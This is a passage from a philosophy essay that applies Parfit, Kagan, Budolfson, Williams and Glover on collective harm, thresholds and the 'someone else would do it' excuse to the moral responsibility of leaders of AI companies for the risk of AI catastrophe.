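Another doubt is whether tiny harms to many people can add up to one grave wrong. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, asks whether a thousand mild headaches equal one life-threatening illness. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, supposes that each shock is just noticeable and compares the Harmless Torturers with a second group, the Inflictors. Each Inflictor also gives a slight shock to a thousand people, but no two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel a faint annoyance for eight hours. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each Harmless Torturer,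 yet her act seems much less wrong. McMahan finds it hard to call her act equally wrong even if she has five thousand victims.

He explains the difference by what each victim ends up suffering. A Harmless Torturer adds to somebody's agony, while an Inflictor causes an annoyance that isn't part of any larger harm to the victim. How wrong an act is therefore depends partly on how great a harm it contributes to for each person. If that is right, the makers of AI are in the torturers' position, because they may be contributing to the death of each person affected, and even a small contribution to a death can be a grave wrong.

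### Does the principle blame people for what others do?

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, found a flaw in Parfit's analysis of the gunmen. To test whether X's shot harmed the victim, we imagine that X did not shoot and leave everything else as it was, including Y's shot. If we test the pair of shots in the same way, we should imagine that only one man fired, since that is enough to remove the pair and is a smaller change than neither man firing. The victim would still have died, so by Parfit's own test the pair did not harm him either. Parfit had assumed that without the pair there would have been no shots at all, an assumption Petersson calls arbitrary.

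He suggests that each gunman also did wrong because his shot started a process that would have killed the victim by itself. That tendency to kill is why the shot belongs to the set, and it can also be why the shot is wrong. He points out that the same holds where nobody acts. If a man eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, and either alone would have killed him at the same moment, we would say that both were bad for him, although neither made a difference and neither was part of a joint act.

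Eggleston's *Does Participation Matter?* (2003) argues that Parfit gives conflicting answers about whether taking part matters. On Parfit's view, Ruth has no reason to join the four rescuers because she would make no difference, yet it matters that X joined Y even though he also made no difference. A rescuer who relied on the principle about sets might stand on the platform where she isn't needed and let ten people die.

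American courts come close to treating participation as important in itself. Eggleston cites a legal rule that makes two people each liable for a whole injury if either one's act would have been enough to cause it. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and one or both of them hit a third hunter. The court held each liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he was not the cause. Shrader-Frechette describes a Michigan case in which the court divided liability among the makers of a harmful drug, DES, by market share. Courts can split compensation this way because it is a fixed sum, but it doesn't follow that blame can be split too. Eggleston himself calls legal liability only a rough guide to moral fault.

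Petersson's version of the principle avoids the worry that it makes people answer for what others do. He takes the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, which may well have been overdetermined, so each crew could say that the fish would have vanished just as fast without its nets. A fisherman's own fishing connects him to the collapse, regardless of whether he belongs to a union or any other group.

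According to Petersson, Frank Jackson made the more basic objection that if X holds his fire, Y does all the killing, and someone who judges acts by their outcomes should not care which of them does it. I think Jackson is right about outcomes, but the many people who do not judge acts by outcomes alone can accept Petersson's account of the gunmen. Jackson also observed that no real gunman could be certain that the other bullet would kill.

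Groups also raise a practical problem, because each member can claim that the others never acted. Shrader-Frechette reports that American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. The government denied responsibility for single exposures by claiming that the many other exposures needed to cause noticeable damage had not occurred. By the time of her report, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. An AI company could make a similar claim after a disaster to which several systems had contributed, and outsiders might find it just as hard to disprove.

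### Parfit changes his mind

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He had come to think that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He still held that the torturers act wrongly, but now explained this by the effects that each person's act had, or that each person had reason to expect.

He began by distinguishing two senses of "right". The objectively right act is what a person ought to do if she knew all the relevant facts, while the subjectively right act is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, and a rescuer knows only that each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. Closing the second gate does the reverse, and closing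 a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is subjectively right, although one of the other gates would certainly have saved all ten. Blame depends on what people had reason to believe, so the subjective sense is the one that matters for blame.

Parfit then went back to the gunmen. In the objective sense, he now held, they acted wrongly together but neither did so individually. Whether each is to blame depends on what he expected:

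- If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think that his bullet would kill, so each is guilty of attempted murder.
- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing.
- If there was no agreement but some chance that the other would hold back, each should have held back too. It could do no harm, and if both had done so the man would have lived.
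- If each had reason to be certain that the other would shoot, the effects of his shot cannot show that he acted wrongly. His motive may still deserve blame.

Parfit imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and is offered a turn on the machines. His uncle tells him that no one else is at work and that lightning has already half-primed the machines. If the uncle is lying and the other torturers primed them, the victims feel exactly the same. Parfit could not see how the source of the priming could matter to what the nephew does to the victims. McMahan agrees, and notes that Parfit expressed the same doubt in a later printing of *Reasons and Persons*.

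The draft also argues that we can't judge what a group does without knowing what each person's act does. To say who belongs to a group of torturers, we have to leave out anyone whose button does nothing, so we must already know what each button does. We can use an equal share of the harm to measure how strong a reason each person has to stop only if every contribution adds the same amount. When the amounts differ, we have to look at what each one adds.

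Parfit thought an act was just as wrong when its harm was spread thinly over thousands of people as when it all fell on one victim. He suggested imagining the harm concentrated on one person, to correct for our weak feelings about large numbers. But he thought blame could differ between equally wrong acts. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet may show a worse character than a bomber who kills them from above the clouds, though what he does is no worse. There is also no fixed quantity of blame to divide among those involved, so two people who commit a murder together do not each deserve only half the blame.

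### A few large companies

AI leaders differ from the Harmless Torturers in several ways, most of which count against them. There are only a few leading companies, and each one's models are so well known that its leader could not claim that nobody would notice if the company had never existed. The problem of imperceptible harm therefore hardly arises. A leader who wants to argue that he makes no difference has to compare himself to the gunmen instead, and say that his rivals would be enough to cause the catastrophe without him.

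Because there are so few companies, a leader can also hope to influence the others. Parfit wrote in 1984 that a person who has done his best given what others do may still have failed. In Parfit's view, he should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether he could have persuaded it to. This demands much more of one fisherman among thousands than of Altman or Amodei, who can speak to their main rivals directly.

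The companies currently cause risk, whereas Parfit's examples mostly involve certain harm. He did discuss small chances, arguing that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people, especially if a reactor has many parts that could each fail on any day. But the rule about the smallest group is harder to apply to risk, because risk comes in degrees. With the three 50% companies discussed earlier, two would have to hold back to reduce the joint risk to 50%, and all three would have to hold back to remove it.

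Even if we agree on a level, the rule may not tell us which companies are in the set. Suppose four companies are racing and the danger lasts as long as at least two of them continue. Three would have to hold back to end it, but there are four possible trios, all the same size, and the rule doesn't single one out. Now suppose a single chip maker supplies all four, and none could continue without it. The smallest group is then the chip maker alone, and the four AI companies drop out of the set, just as Y did when he killed a doomed man to save someone else. That can't be right, since a leader does not become innocent because a supplier or a government could have stopped him.

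Both problems disappear if we count a company as a member whenever it belongs to some group that has no superfluous members and could have prevented the harm by acting differently. This includes all four companies and the chip maker, but still excludes Fred Astaire and any AI company whose products are too weak to affect the danger. The definition is broad, and might even include the leaders' parents, without whom there would have been no leaders. Parfit's answer was that Hitler's parents did something terrible, in the objective sense, when they had a child, but no one blames them because they could not have known. The heads of the leading companies cannot use that excuse, because they know about the danger.

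Suppose a company is in the set but could leave it without lowering the danger. Under the 1984 principle, its leader still acts wrongly by staying, and Petersson's account gives the same result as long as the company's own system could cause the catastrophe. Under the rule about rescuers, a person has no reason to add useless help when the group is already large enough without him. That rule does not give the leader a reason to add to a harm, and if it did, both gunmen could use it. Ruth may leave the platform because she can save ten people elsewhere. To justify staying, a leader would need something comparable, such as proof that his company's presence makes the whole race safer.

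On the 1988 view, whether a leader should leave depends on what the other companies might do. If leaving sacrifices nothing that matters morally, and there is any chance that enough others will follow, he should leave. If leaving by himself would make things worse, he has to weigh the chance that others follow against the chance that they don't. Suppose the risk would fall by ten percentage points if the others followed, and rise by one point if they did not, because a careless rival would gain ground. If p is the probability that they follow, leaving lowers the expected risk when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one in eleven (about 9%). These numbers are invented, but they show that a leader may need little confidence in his rivals before he ought to leave first.

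The two views lead to different conclusions only when a leader has good reason to be certain that, if he stopped, no one would follow and nothing would improve. A leader will rarely have such a reason in a race among a handful of companies that watch each other closely. If he did, the later Parfit would ask why he was still building. Parfit thought that a gunman who fired only to spare his comrades from bearing the responsibility alone might or might not deserve blame, depending on the details. A leader who keeps building to make a fortune has a worse motive than that gunman.

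## Kagan's threshold argument and the expected harm of one contribution

By 1988 Parfit thought we should judge each person by the effects his own act had, or that he had reason to expect. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that this standard does not excuse people whose acts will almost certainly change nothing, because a small chance of causing a great harm can count against an act as heavily as the certainty of causing a small one. He is defending consequentialism, the view that only results decide what people ought to do, but anyone who gives results some weight can use his argument.

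His first examples are about pollution. If a factory owner poisons a stream and a girl dies from drinking the water, a consequentialist can easily say what he did wrong, since she would otherwise have lived. Now suppose that thousands of factories release toxins from tall chimneys, and the wind scatters them so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Many people fall ill, but each owner can say that one molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health. Kagan mentions several ways of condemning the owners anyway, such as asking what would happen if everyone did the same, or charging each owner with an equal share of the illness. He sets them aside because they do not look at what difference each owner's act makes. His own argument has five steps:

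1. People should not do something if its expected results are worse than those of an alternative. (To find the expected result, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add them up.)
2. When many acts together cause a harm, there is always some number of acts at which one more makes things worse. That one more act is the trigger.
3. Someone who does not know how close the total is to such a number has to allow some chance that his own act will matter.
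4. If triggers are rare, each one does correspondingly more harm, so the expected harm of one act is about equal to the total harm divided by the number of acts.
5. In the cases that worry us, the total harm is greater than the total benefit.

In the simplest case, n people act, their acts together bring a benefit g, and one of the acts triggers a harm B. Each act is certain to add g/n to the benefit and has a 1/n chance of triggering B, so its expected value is g/n − B/n. If B is greater than g, each act does more expected harm than good, and nobody should do it.

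### The butcher's counter

Kagan's main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper gains from eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so a single purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer and die. The expected harm is the suffering and death of one chicken (1/25 × 25 = 1), the same as if the butcher ordered the chickens one at a time.

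Kagan imagines a light on the counter that is usually green but turns yellow after 24 sales. A shopper who sees green can buy without affecting any chickens, while one who sees yellow knows that buying will harm 25. Real shoppers have no such light, so they can't tell which kind of purchase they are making.

Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home, including the person who made the fiftieth purchase. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them makes a difference, because with 49 sales he would have ordered only one crate. A shopper who has no idea what the total will be has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25. The same reasoning works for any reorder number.

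Alastair Norcross made a similar argument in 2004, which Budolfson quotes in order to attack it in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018). Suppose that each American chicken-eater eats 25 chickens a year, and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected number spared is 25 a year, the same number that person used to eat. Norcross answered "Not at all" when he asked whether so small a chance made the chicken-eater blameless.

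Kagan admits that his argument depends on the shopper not knowing whether a purchase will trigger a new order. He imagines a caller who proves to the shopper that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The shopper now knows that a 67th purchase will harm no chickens, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, unless it encourages other people to eat more chicken. An AI leader who says that his company's exit would change nothing is claiming similar knowledge about the AI race.

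### Is there always a threshold?

The Harmless Torturers case looks like a counterexample to the claim that every such harm has a trigger. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that tortures a single victim, and no one switch seems to make a difference he can feel. If none does, nobody has even a small chance of making his pain worse.

Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. The victim would say he is not in pain with no switches on, and that he is in pain with a thousand on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be very slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort 10 times out of 100 at one setting and 11 times at the next. He might also miss the change when comparing only those two settings, but notice it when comparing each with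 no current.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that Kagan confuses what the victim feels with what he reports. At every setting the victim may truthfully say that it feels just like the last one, and at some point he may also say that he is now in pain. The two answers are consistent if "feels the same as" is not transitive. Colours seem to work this way, since neighbouring shades on a chart can look identical while the shades at either end look quite different.

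Spiekermann would look instead at the smallest sets of acts that together make a difference someone can feel. Suppose the victim never notices one more switch but always notices two. Someone who flips a switch then adds to the expected harm as long as it is uncertain whether a second person will flip one too. If the other 999 people have already flipped their switches and cannot undo it, Spiekermann thinks the last person does nothing wrong by joining in, because the others no longer have a choice to make.

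In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her research, Nefsky (2016) also says that in some cases an individual act has no chance of making a difference. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, discusses an example from Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan in which two poor communities have equal claims to a large supply of clean water, and fairness requires a roughly even split. Giving one side a few more drops does not make the split any less fair, although giving it enough drops would. Asking people whether they are in pain cannot test this, because fairness is not a feeling.

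Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion without relying on what victims report. If one tower is exactly as tall as a second, and the second is exactly as tall as a third, the first is exactly as tall as the third. "Exactly as painful as" and "exactly as fair as" work the same way. So if the pain is worse with a thousand switches on than with none, at least one setting is not exactly as painful as the one before it, whether or not the victim can tell. A difference in pain can be too small for the sufferer to detect, just as a difference in temperature can be too small for a given thermometer to show.

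He admits one gap in this defence. Two outcomes may not be exactly equal even though neither is better than the other, as might be true of a career in philosophy and a career in journalism. If each switch changed the kind of pain as well as making it slightly more intense, no single switch might make things worse, even though all of them together would. Hedden suspects that climate change is partly like this, since a little more warming harms some people and helps others.

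Even then, he argues, a person who has no idea what the others will do should not flip her switch. The total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n if she flips it, and any number from 0 to n − 1 if she does not. The totals from 1 to n − 1 have the same probability either way, so she only has to compare a 1/n chance of the worst outcome if she flips with a 1/n chance of the best if she does not. This argument relies on a disputed theory of how to choose between outcomes that we cannot rank precisely.

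Philosophers still disagree about Kagan's argument. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan and Norcross's approach "untenable" for Nefsky's reasons. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings but thinks she has not shown that his conclusion is false. The dispute matters much less for an AI catastrophe than for mild pain or fairness, because a disaster that kills everyone either happens or does not. The point at which a race becomes fatal is a threshold even if it depends on luck and nobody can ever find it.

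### Slack

Budolfson's objection is more practical. He argues that even if every case has thresholds, one person's chance of crossing one can be far smaller than 1/n. In his example, Richard makes paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. On Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more shirt. But given his sales record, Richard has almost no chance of selling exactly 18,001 shirts this month, so the expected effect of buying one is close to zero.

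Real markets also have slack. A supermarket can sell its out-of-date meat to a dog-food plant, so a small fall in demand need not reach the farm. Ranchers who rent grazing land from the American government tend to keep as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever price they expect. Budolfson thinks even small buffers are enough if they are reliable. He compares this to an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead. The chance that a single vote decides the result is then almost zero, far smaller than one divided by the number of voters. We can't work out one person's expected effect by dividing the total effect by the number of people, because we also need to know how far their combined contributions are from the nearest threshold.

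Hedden replies that slack only moves thresholds further apart, and that crossing one should then have a larger effect. Ranchers may ignore a change in price for a year, but lower profits leave them with less money to invest the year after, and some will eventually switch from cattle to sheep. He also points out that the T-shirt example works only because we know Richard's usual sales and his reorder point. Not even industry experts know the equivalent facts about the world's chickens, so a shopper who knows that the system has slack still doesn't know how much is left.

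Hedden grants that the evidence could favour Budolfson in a particular case, and that no a priori argument can rule this out. But an expected effect far below the average may still be enough to make a purchase wrong. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one chicken is wrong even if it adds only 0.01 to the expected number of chickens raised.

Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think that Hedden and others have answered both Nefsky and Budolfson. They also accept Norcross's point that in practice people can never be certain that their act is superfluous, but that if it very probably is, their reason to hold back is much weaker. That seems right, and it means that what Kagan's argument implies for a person depends on what that person knows. The head of a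 leading AI company, for example, knows much more about the AI industry than a shopper knows about chicken farming.

### One company's exit

Suppose a leading AI company stops building more powerful systems and no one else does that work instead. If this lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected 8 million lives. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000. If other companies did the work instead, they could cancel the benefit or even make the expected harm greater than if the first company had continued.

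A company can add to the risk by building a system that might itself cause the catastrophe, and Kagan's threshold argument isn't needed to show this. In a footnote, he mentions cases in which each person has his own chance of triggering the harm whatever the others do, so the size of the group doesn't matter. A system that escapes its makers' control is close to such a case, because no intermediary like the butcher in Kagan's example absorbs the effect of what the company does.

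A company can also add to the risk by speeding up everyone else, and here there may well be a threshold. In an invented example, dangerous systems will arrive in five years if the company carries on and three months later if it stops. A catastrophe is possible only if they arrive before researchers discover how to control them. That discovery is equally likely to come in any month of the next ten years, so the chance that it comes in the three extra months is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. If arriving too early leads to catastrophe one time in ten, stopping lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points and saves an expected 20 million lives. Most likely the three months make no difference, because the discovery comes before or after them. Even so, on these assumptions a delay of one day would save about 220,000 lives in expectation.

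Budolfson could object that the real race has slack, so one company's exit might not delay anything. But slack is much less likely to absorb a large contribution than a small one. Suppose a wholesaler buys 5,000 of Richard's T-shirts beyond his usual sales. Richard would otherwise sell between 14,000 and 16,000, so he now sells between 19,000 and 21,000. That is certain to pass 18,000, and he prints 5,000 more the next month. The wholesaler's expected effect is one extra shirt for each shirt bought, as Kagan's reasoning implies, although a single shopper's is close to zero. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so each is more like the wholesaler than the shopper.

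According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about Nefsky's survey of the debate, she has argued that the doubtful cases involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one. The head of a company that sets the pace for its rivals may be in neither position. Budolfson's buffers also have to be reliable, and Richard's are because he deliberately prints far more shirts than he expects to sell. Hedden notes that if one producer arranges things so that demand stays well away from the threshold, a buyer can be fairly sure of making no difference even without knowing the numbers. But no single company or government controls the AI race well enough to keep it at a safe distance from disaster.

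Some slack may remain in the AI race all the same:

- A company whose models lag well behind the best ones may have no effect on when dangerous systems arrive. Its leader would be like a shopper who sees a green light, at least until the company catches up.
- Chips or electricity may limit the whole industry, as grazing permits limit ranchers. If other companies would buy whatever chips the first gave up, its exit might reduce the total very little, though this is really a form of replacement.
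- Rivals may already be working as fast as they can, so that one fewer competitor does not slow them down.
- One more hire or one more week of training is a much smaller contribution than a whole company, and a buffer could absorb it.

A leader would need evidence that one of these applies to him. Hedden observes that further evidence usually lowers a person's estimate of their expected effect, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold, but raises it for someone who is near one. A leader who learns that his rivals bring forward their releases whenever he announces one has evidence that he is near a threshold.

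Slack would also have to be very large to remove the reason to stop. If it cut the effect of an exit from 0.1 to 0.001 percentage points, the expected saving would still be 80,000 lives. There would be no expected saving only if the exit had no effect or raised the risk. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, it is sensible to let that person off, and the fault lies with the others. But a leader, like a real gunman, can rarely be certain of that.

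### Uncertainty, benefits and blame

Nobody knows how much one company's exit would lower the risk. The figures of 0.1 percentage points and one in a million differ by a factor of a thousand, and no experiment could show which is closer. Nye and colleagues argue that people can use this kind of reasoning without exact probabilities. That is true when every plausible figure supports the same choice. If a leader's honest estimates of the reduction range from one in a million to one in a thousand, he has a reason to stop wherever in that range the truth lies. But if he also sees a real chance that stopping would raise the risk, because a careful company would lose its influence over the others, he may not be able to work out even whether to stay or leave.

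Very small chances of vast harms cause a different problem. Peter Singer, in a passage that Budolfson quotes, treats the certainty of saving ten chickens as no better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000. By the same rule, a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everybody is as bad as killing one person for certain. Many people will doubt that, and nobody can estimate such a small chance. A leader could also cite an equally tiny chance that his company will save everybody, and the two guesses would cancel out. If he counted extinction as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero would give the same infinite expected loss, and he could not tell a careful company from a reckless one. The case for stopping is much more secure at 0.1 percentage points, or a 1 in 1,000 chance. That is ten times larger than the chance in Norcross's example, and people take chances of that size seriously when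 they buy insurance or board an aircraft.

The calculation must also include the benefits, as Kagan's formula does. Suppose that one company's exit would delay new medicines and so lead to a million deaths. Its leader should stop if stopping would save an expected 8 million lives but, at least as far as expected lives are concerned, carry on if it would save only 8,000. He can't compare his own small share of the risk with all the good that AI might do, because he may count only the benefits that would be lost if his company stopped. If he believes that rivals would build much the same systems without him, he has to believe that they would produce much the same medicines too.

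Even if the expected harm of a leader's contribution outweighs its expected benefit, that does not by itself show that he is to blame. Kagan says only that consequentialism "condemns" acts with bad expected results and that people should not do them. He deliberately avoids calling them wrong or forbidden. Most of these acts turn out to do no harm, and he leaves open what exactly justifies condemning them.

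Nefsky objects that reasoning from expected harm is too strict, because it would condemn an occasional drive to the woods for a hike by someone who otherwise emits very little carbon. Nye and colleagues answer her with Norcross's view that whether an act is wrong depends not only on whether the stronger reasons are against it but also on the context, including whether blame, guilt or shame would be appropriate. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* defends Norcross's approach against the worry that it leaves no proper place for blame. Whatever we think of his theory, most people would hesitate to blame the hiker, because the expected harm is small and the rest of her conduct is good. Those reasons would do little to excuse a leader whose decision causes 8 million deaths in expectation.

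Blame also depends on how a leader reached his decision. Suppose two leaders have the same evidence, which shows that stopping would probably save a great many lives, and both carry on. One made a serious attempt to work out what would happen if he stopped, asked people who disagreed with him, and made an honest mistake. The other never tried, because he wanted to win. Both decisions are equally wrong on Kagan's argument, but the second leader is much more to blame.

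## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Kagan's argument gives a leader a reason to stop if stopping would lower the risk, but another company might do the same work instead. If that company would be just as careful, the leader can argue that stopping would make no difference. If it would be less careful, the leader can claim to be the lesser evil. People easily switch from one argument to the other, but the two need different evidence and fail for different reasons.

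### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, and Williams attacks it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons.

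The older man is not keen on them either, but he says that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. This is the no-difference argument. He also makes the lesser-evil claim, that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research along with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and he doubted that this could be the right answer.

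The second point works only because George would do the job less well than the other man, so he would do some good just by keeping an enthusiast out of the post. The head of a leading AI company can't say this, because he has to work about as fast as his rivals to stay at the front. He has to claim instead that his company builds equally powerful systems more safely, or that being at the front lets him influence how the others behave. Either claim may be true, but George's argument didn't depend on showing anything like it.

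Geoffrey Hinton relied only on the first point and did not claim to have kept out anybody worse. In 2023 he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have", according to Fortune (2023). The excuse does not seem to have consoled him much, since he also said he regretted his life's work.

The trouble with the normal excuse is that almost anyone can use it. Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined it in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is also a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. Glover pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or as the chief torturer for the police in apartheid South Africa. If the excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for them too. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but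 Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

The lesser-evil claim has a similar problem, because what someone does with a position matters at least as much as whom they kept out of it. Suppose a man takes a job as a prison-camp guard because the other applicant is a sadist. Most of us would admire him if he used the job to smuggle prisoners out, but if he only followed every order politely, we would think much less of his reason, even though the prisoners would be slightly better off than under the sadist.

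### The stand-by who never acts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in 1969 that helps explain why the torturer's excuse sounds so weak. Black wants Jones to do something, say kill a man, but would rather not get involved. He waits while Jones makes up his mind, and will step in and make him do it only if Jones is about to decide against it. But Jones decides to kill the man for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the killing, yet he seems fully responsible for it, because Black played no part in it.

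Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He proposed that having no alternative excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

A leader has more freedom than Jones. Black would have forced Jones to do the killing himself, whereas a rival company would build the system without the leader. If Jones is responsible for a killing he could not have avoided, it is hard to see how a leader, who could have refused, could be less responsible just because a rival was ready to build the system.

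Jones knew nothing about Black, but a leader knows about his rivals and may be building only because of them, which is a difference in his favour. If he would build for the money or the glory even with no rivals, they are as irrelevant to his responsibility as Black is to Jones's. If he would stop without them, they are part of his reason for building, but they don't force him to build. He has considered what they are likely to do and decided that building is best, so his appeal to them is a justification for that choice and has to be judged as one.

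Peter van Inwagen replied to Frankfurt in 1978 that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. Suppose Gunnar shoots Ridley dead, but something else would have killed Ridley if Gunnar had not fired. According to van Inwagen, Gunnar is responsible for the particular death he caused, because a death with a different cause would have been a different event. But he is not responsible for the fact that Ridley is dead, because Ridley would have been dead whatever Gunnar did.

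If van Inwagen is right, a leader whose rivals were certain to build dangerous AI is not responsible for the fact that dangerous AI exists. This does not help him much, because people would blame him for building his own system, exposing people to it, and any deaths it causes, and he is still responsible for those. The view also has an odd implication if three leaders build dangerous AI and none could have prevented it alone because the other two would have built it anyway. None of them is then responsible for its existence, although nobody else built it.

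A person can be responsible for an act without being to blame for it. A surgeon is responsible for cutting her patient open, but nobody blames her if the operation was a good idea. So, given Frankfurt's case, the leader can't claim that the act was not really his, but it may still have been the right thing to do.

### What a refusal can change

Glover himself replied that the scientist's argument leaves out relevant consequences. Even if another scientist would certainly take the job, it doesn't follow that taking it and refusing it are equally good.

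Who takes the job affects what other work gets done. A scientist who turns it down out of concern for others will probably look for something useful to work on. The other applicants, who are not choosing on that basis, are less likely to do so if they are rejected. So refusing may lead to useful research that would not otherwise be done. The same is true of AI companies on a much larger scale, since a company that stopped building more powerful systems could use its staff and computers to make existing ones safe.

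Another consideration is the effect on other people in the field. A respected scientist who takes the job makes such work more respectable. If he refuses on principle, he discredits it a little and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A disappointed applicant has no such effect, because he would complain about the job market rather than the work. Glover also thought about the effect on the scientist himself. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

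Glover admitted that these effects will not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody and have no better work to do. But he contrasted this scientist, who resembles George, with a figure like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with everybody else could make a great difference. Williams similarly dismissed the idea that George might set a bad precedent, because George was not in a public enough position. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk are far closer to Russell than to George. If one of them gave up the race and said why, governments, investors and his rivals' employees would notice.

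Some of these effects can feed on themselves, in what Glover called spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too, which causes more selling. When a small party gains votes, other voters start to think it could win. He warned that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. Investment in AI plausibly spirals in both directions. A new company attracts money to the field and alarms its rivals, who then raise more. The exit of a leading company might make investors and researchers reconsider their involvement. So a leader who assumes that a rival would fill his place and nothing else would change is probably overlooking the largest effects of what he does.

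### Letting someone else do worse

These side effects answer the no-difference argument, but they don't refute the lesser-evil claim, because a careless rival might do more harm than all of them combined. Williams's other well-known case involves such a choice. Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians after a protest against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the chance to shoot one of them. If he does, the rest will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

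Williams objected to the idea that Jim, if he refused, would be responsible for the twenty deaths as if he had caused them, though he did not say that Jim should refuse. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot. If the captain said to Jim, "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, Williams wrote, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, if a careful AI company dropped out and a rival then caused a disaster, the rival would have done so by its own choice, and the leader who dropped out would not have caused it. But by the same reasoning, a leader who stays in can't say that his rivals leave him no alternative.

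Glover was less sympathetic to refusal. He considered a principle he took from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Glover objected that someone who follows this principle in a case like Jim's keeps his own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He thought we confuse judging people with judging what they do. If Jim said that he could not bring himself to shoot, we could admire his character and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him much less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and now knew that he should protect his integrity, even though nineteen people he could have saved would die.

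Glover seems right that a leader should not let everyone face a greater danger just to avoid taking part in it. But Jim knows that Pedro will shoot, how many will die either way, and that the man he shoots would have died anyway. An AI leader knows none of this about his rivals. Jim also makes nothing worse by accepting the offer, whereas a company that joins the race may speed it up.

### When rivals are the only justification left

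In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character. Writing only for himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's whole future in double digits, and thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody alive.

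Carlsmith does not think medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build it "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead." He adds that some versions of this appeal are bad, such as saying that others will build it anyway and you want to be part of the action.

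If Carlsmith is right, the argument from benefits fails, and the only case left for building superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise build it. A leader who relies on that argument has no reason to build if nobody else will, so he should want a way to stop everyone. Carlsmith, too, would like governments and companies to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

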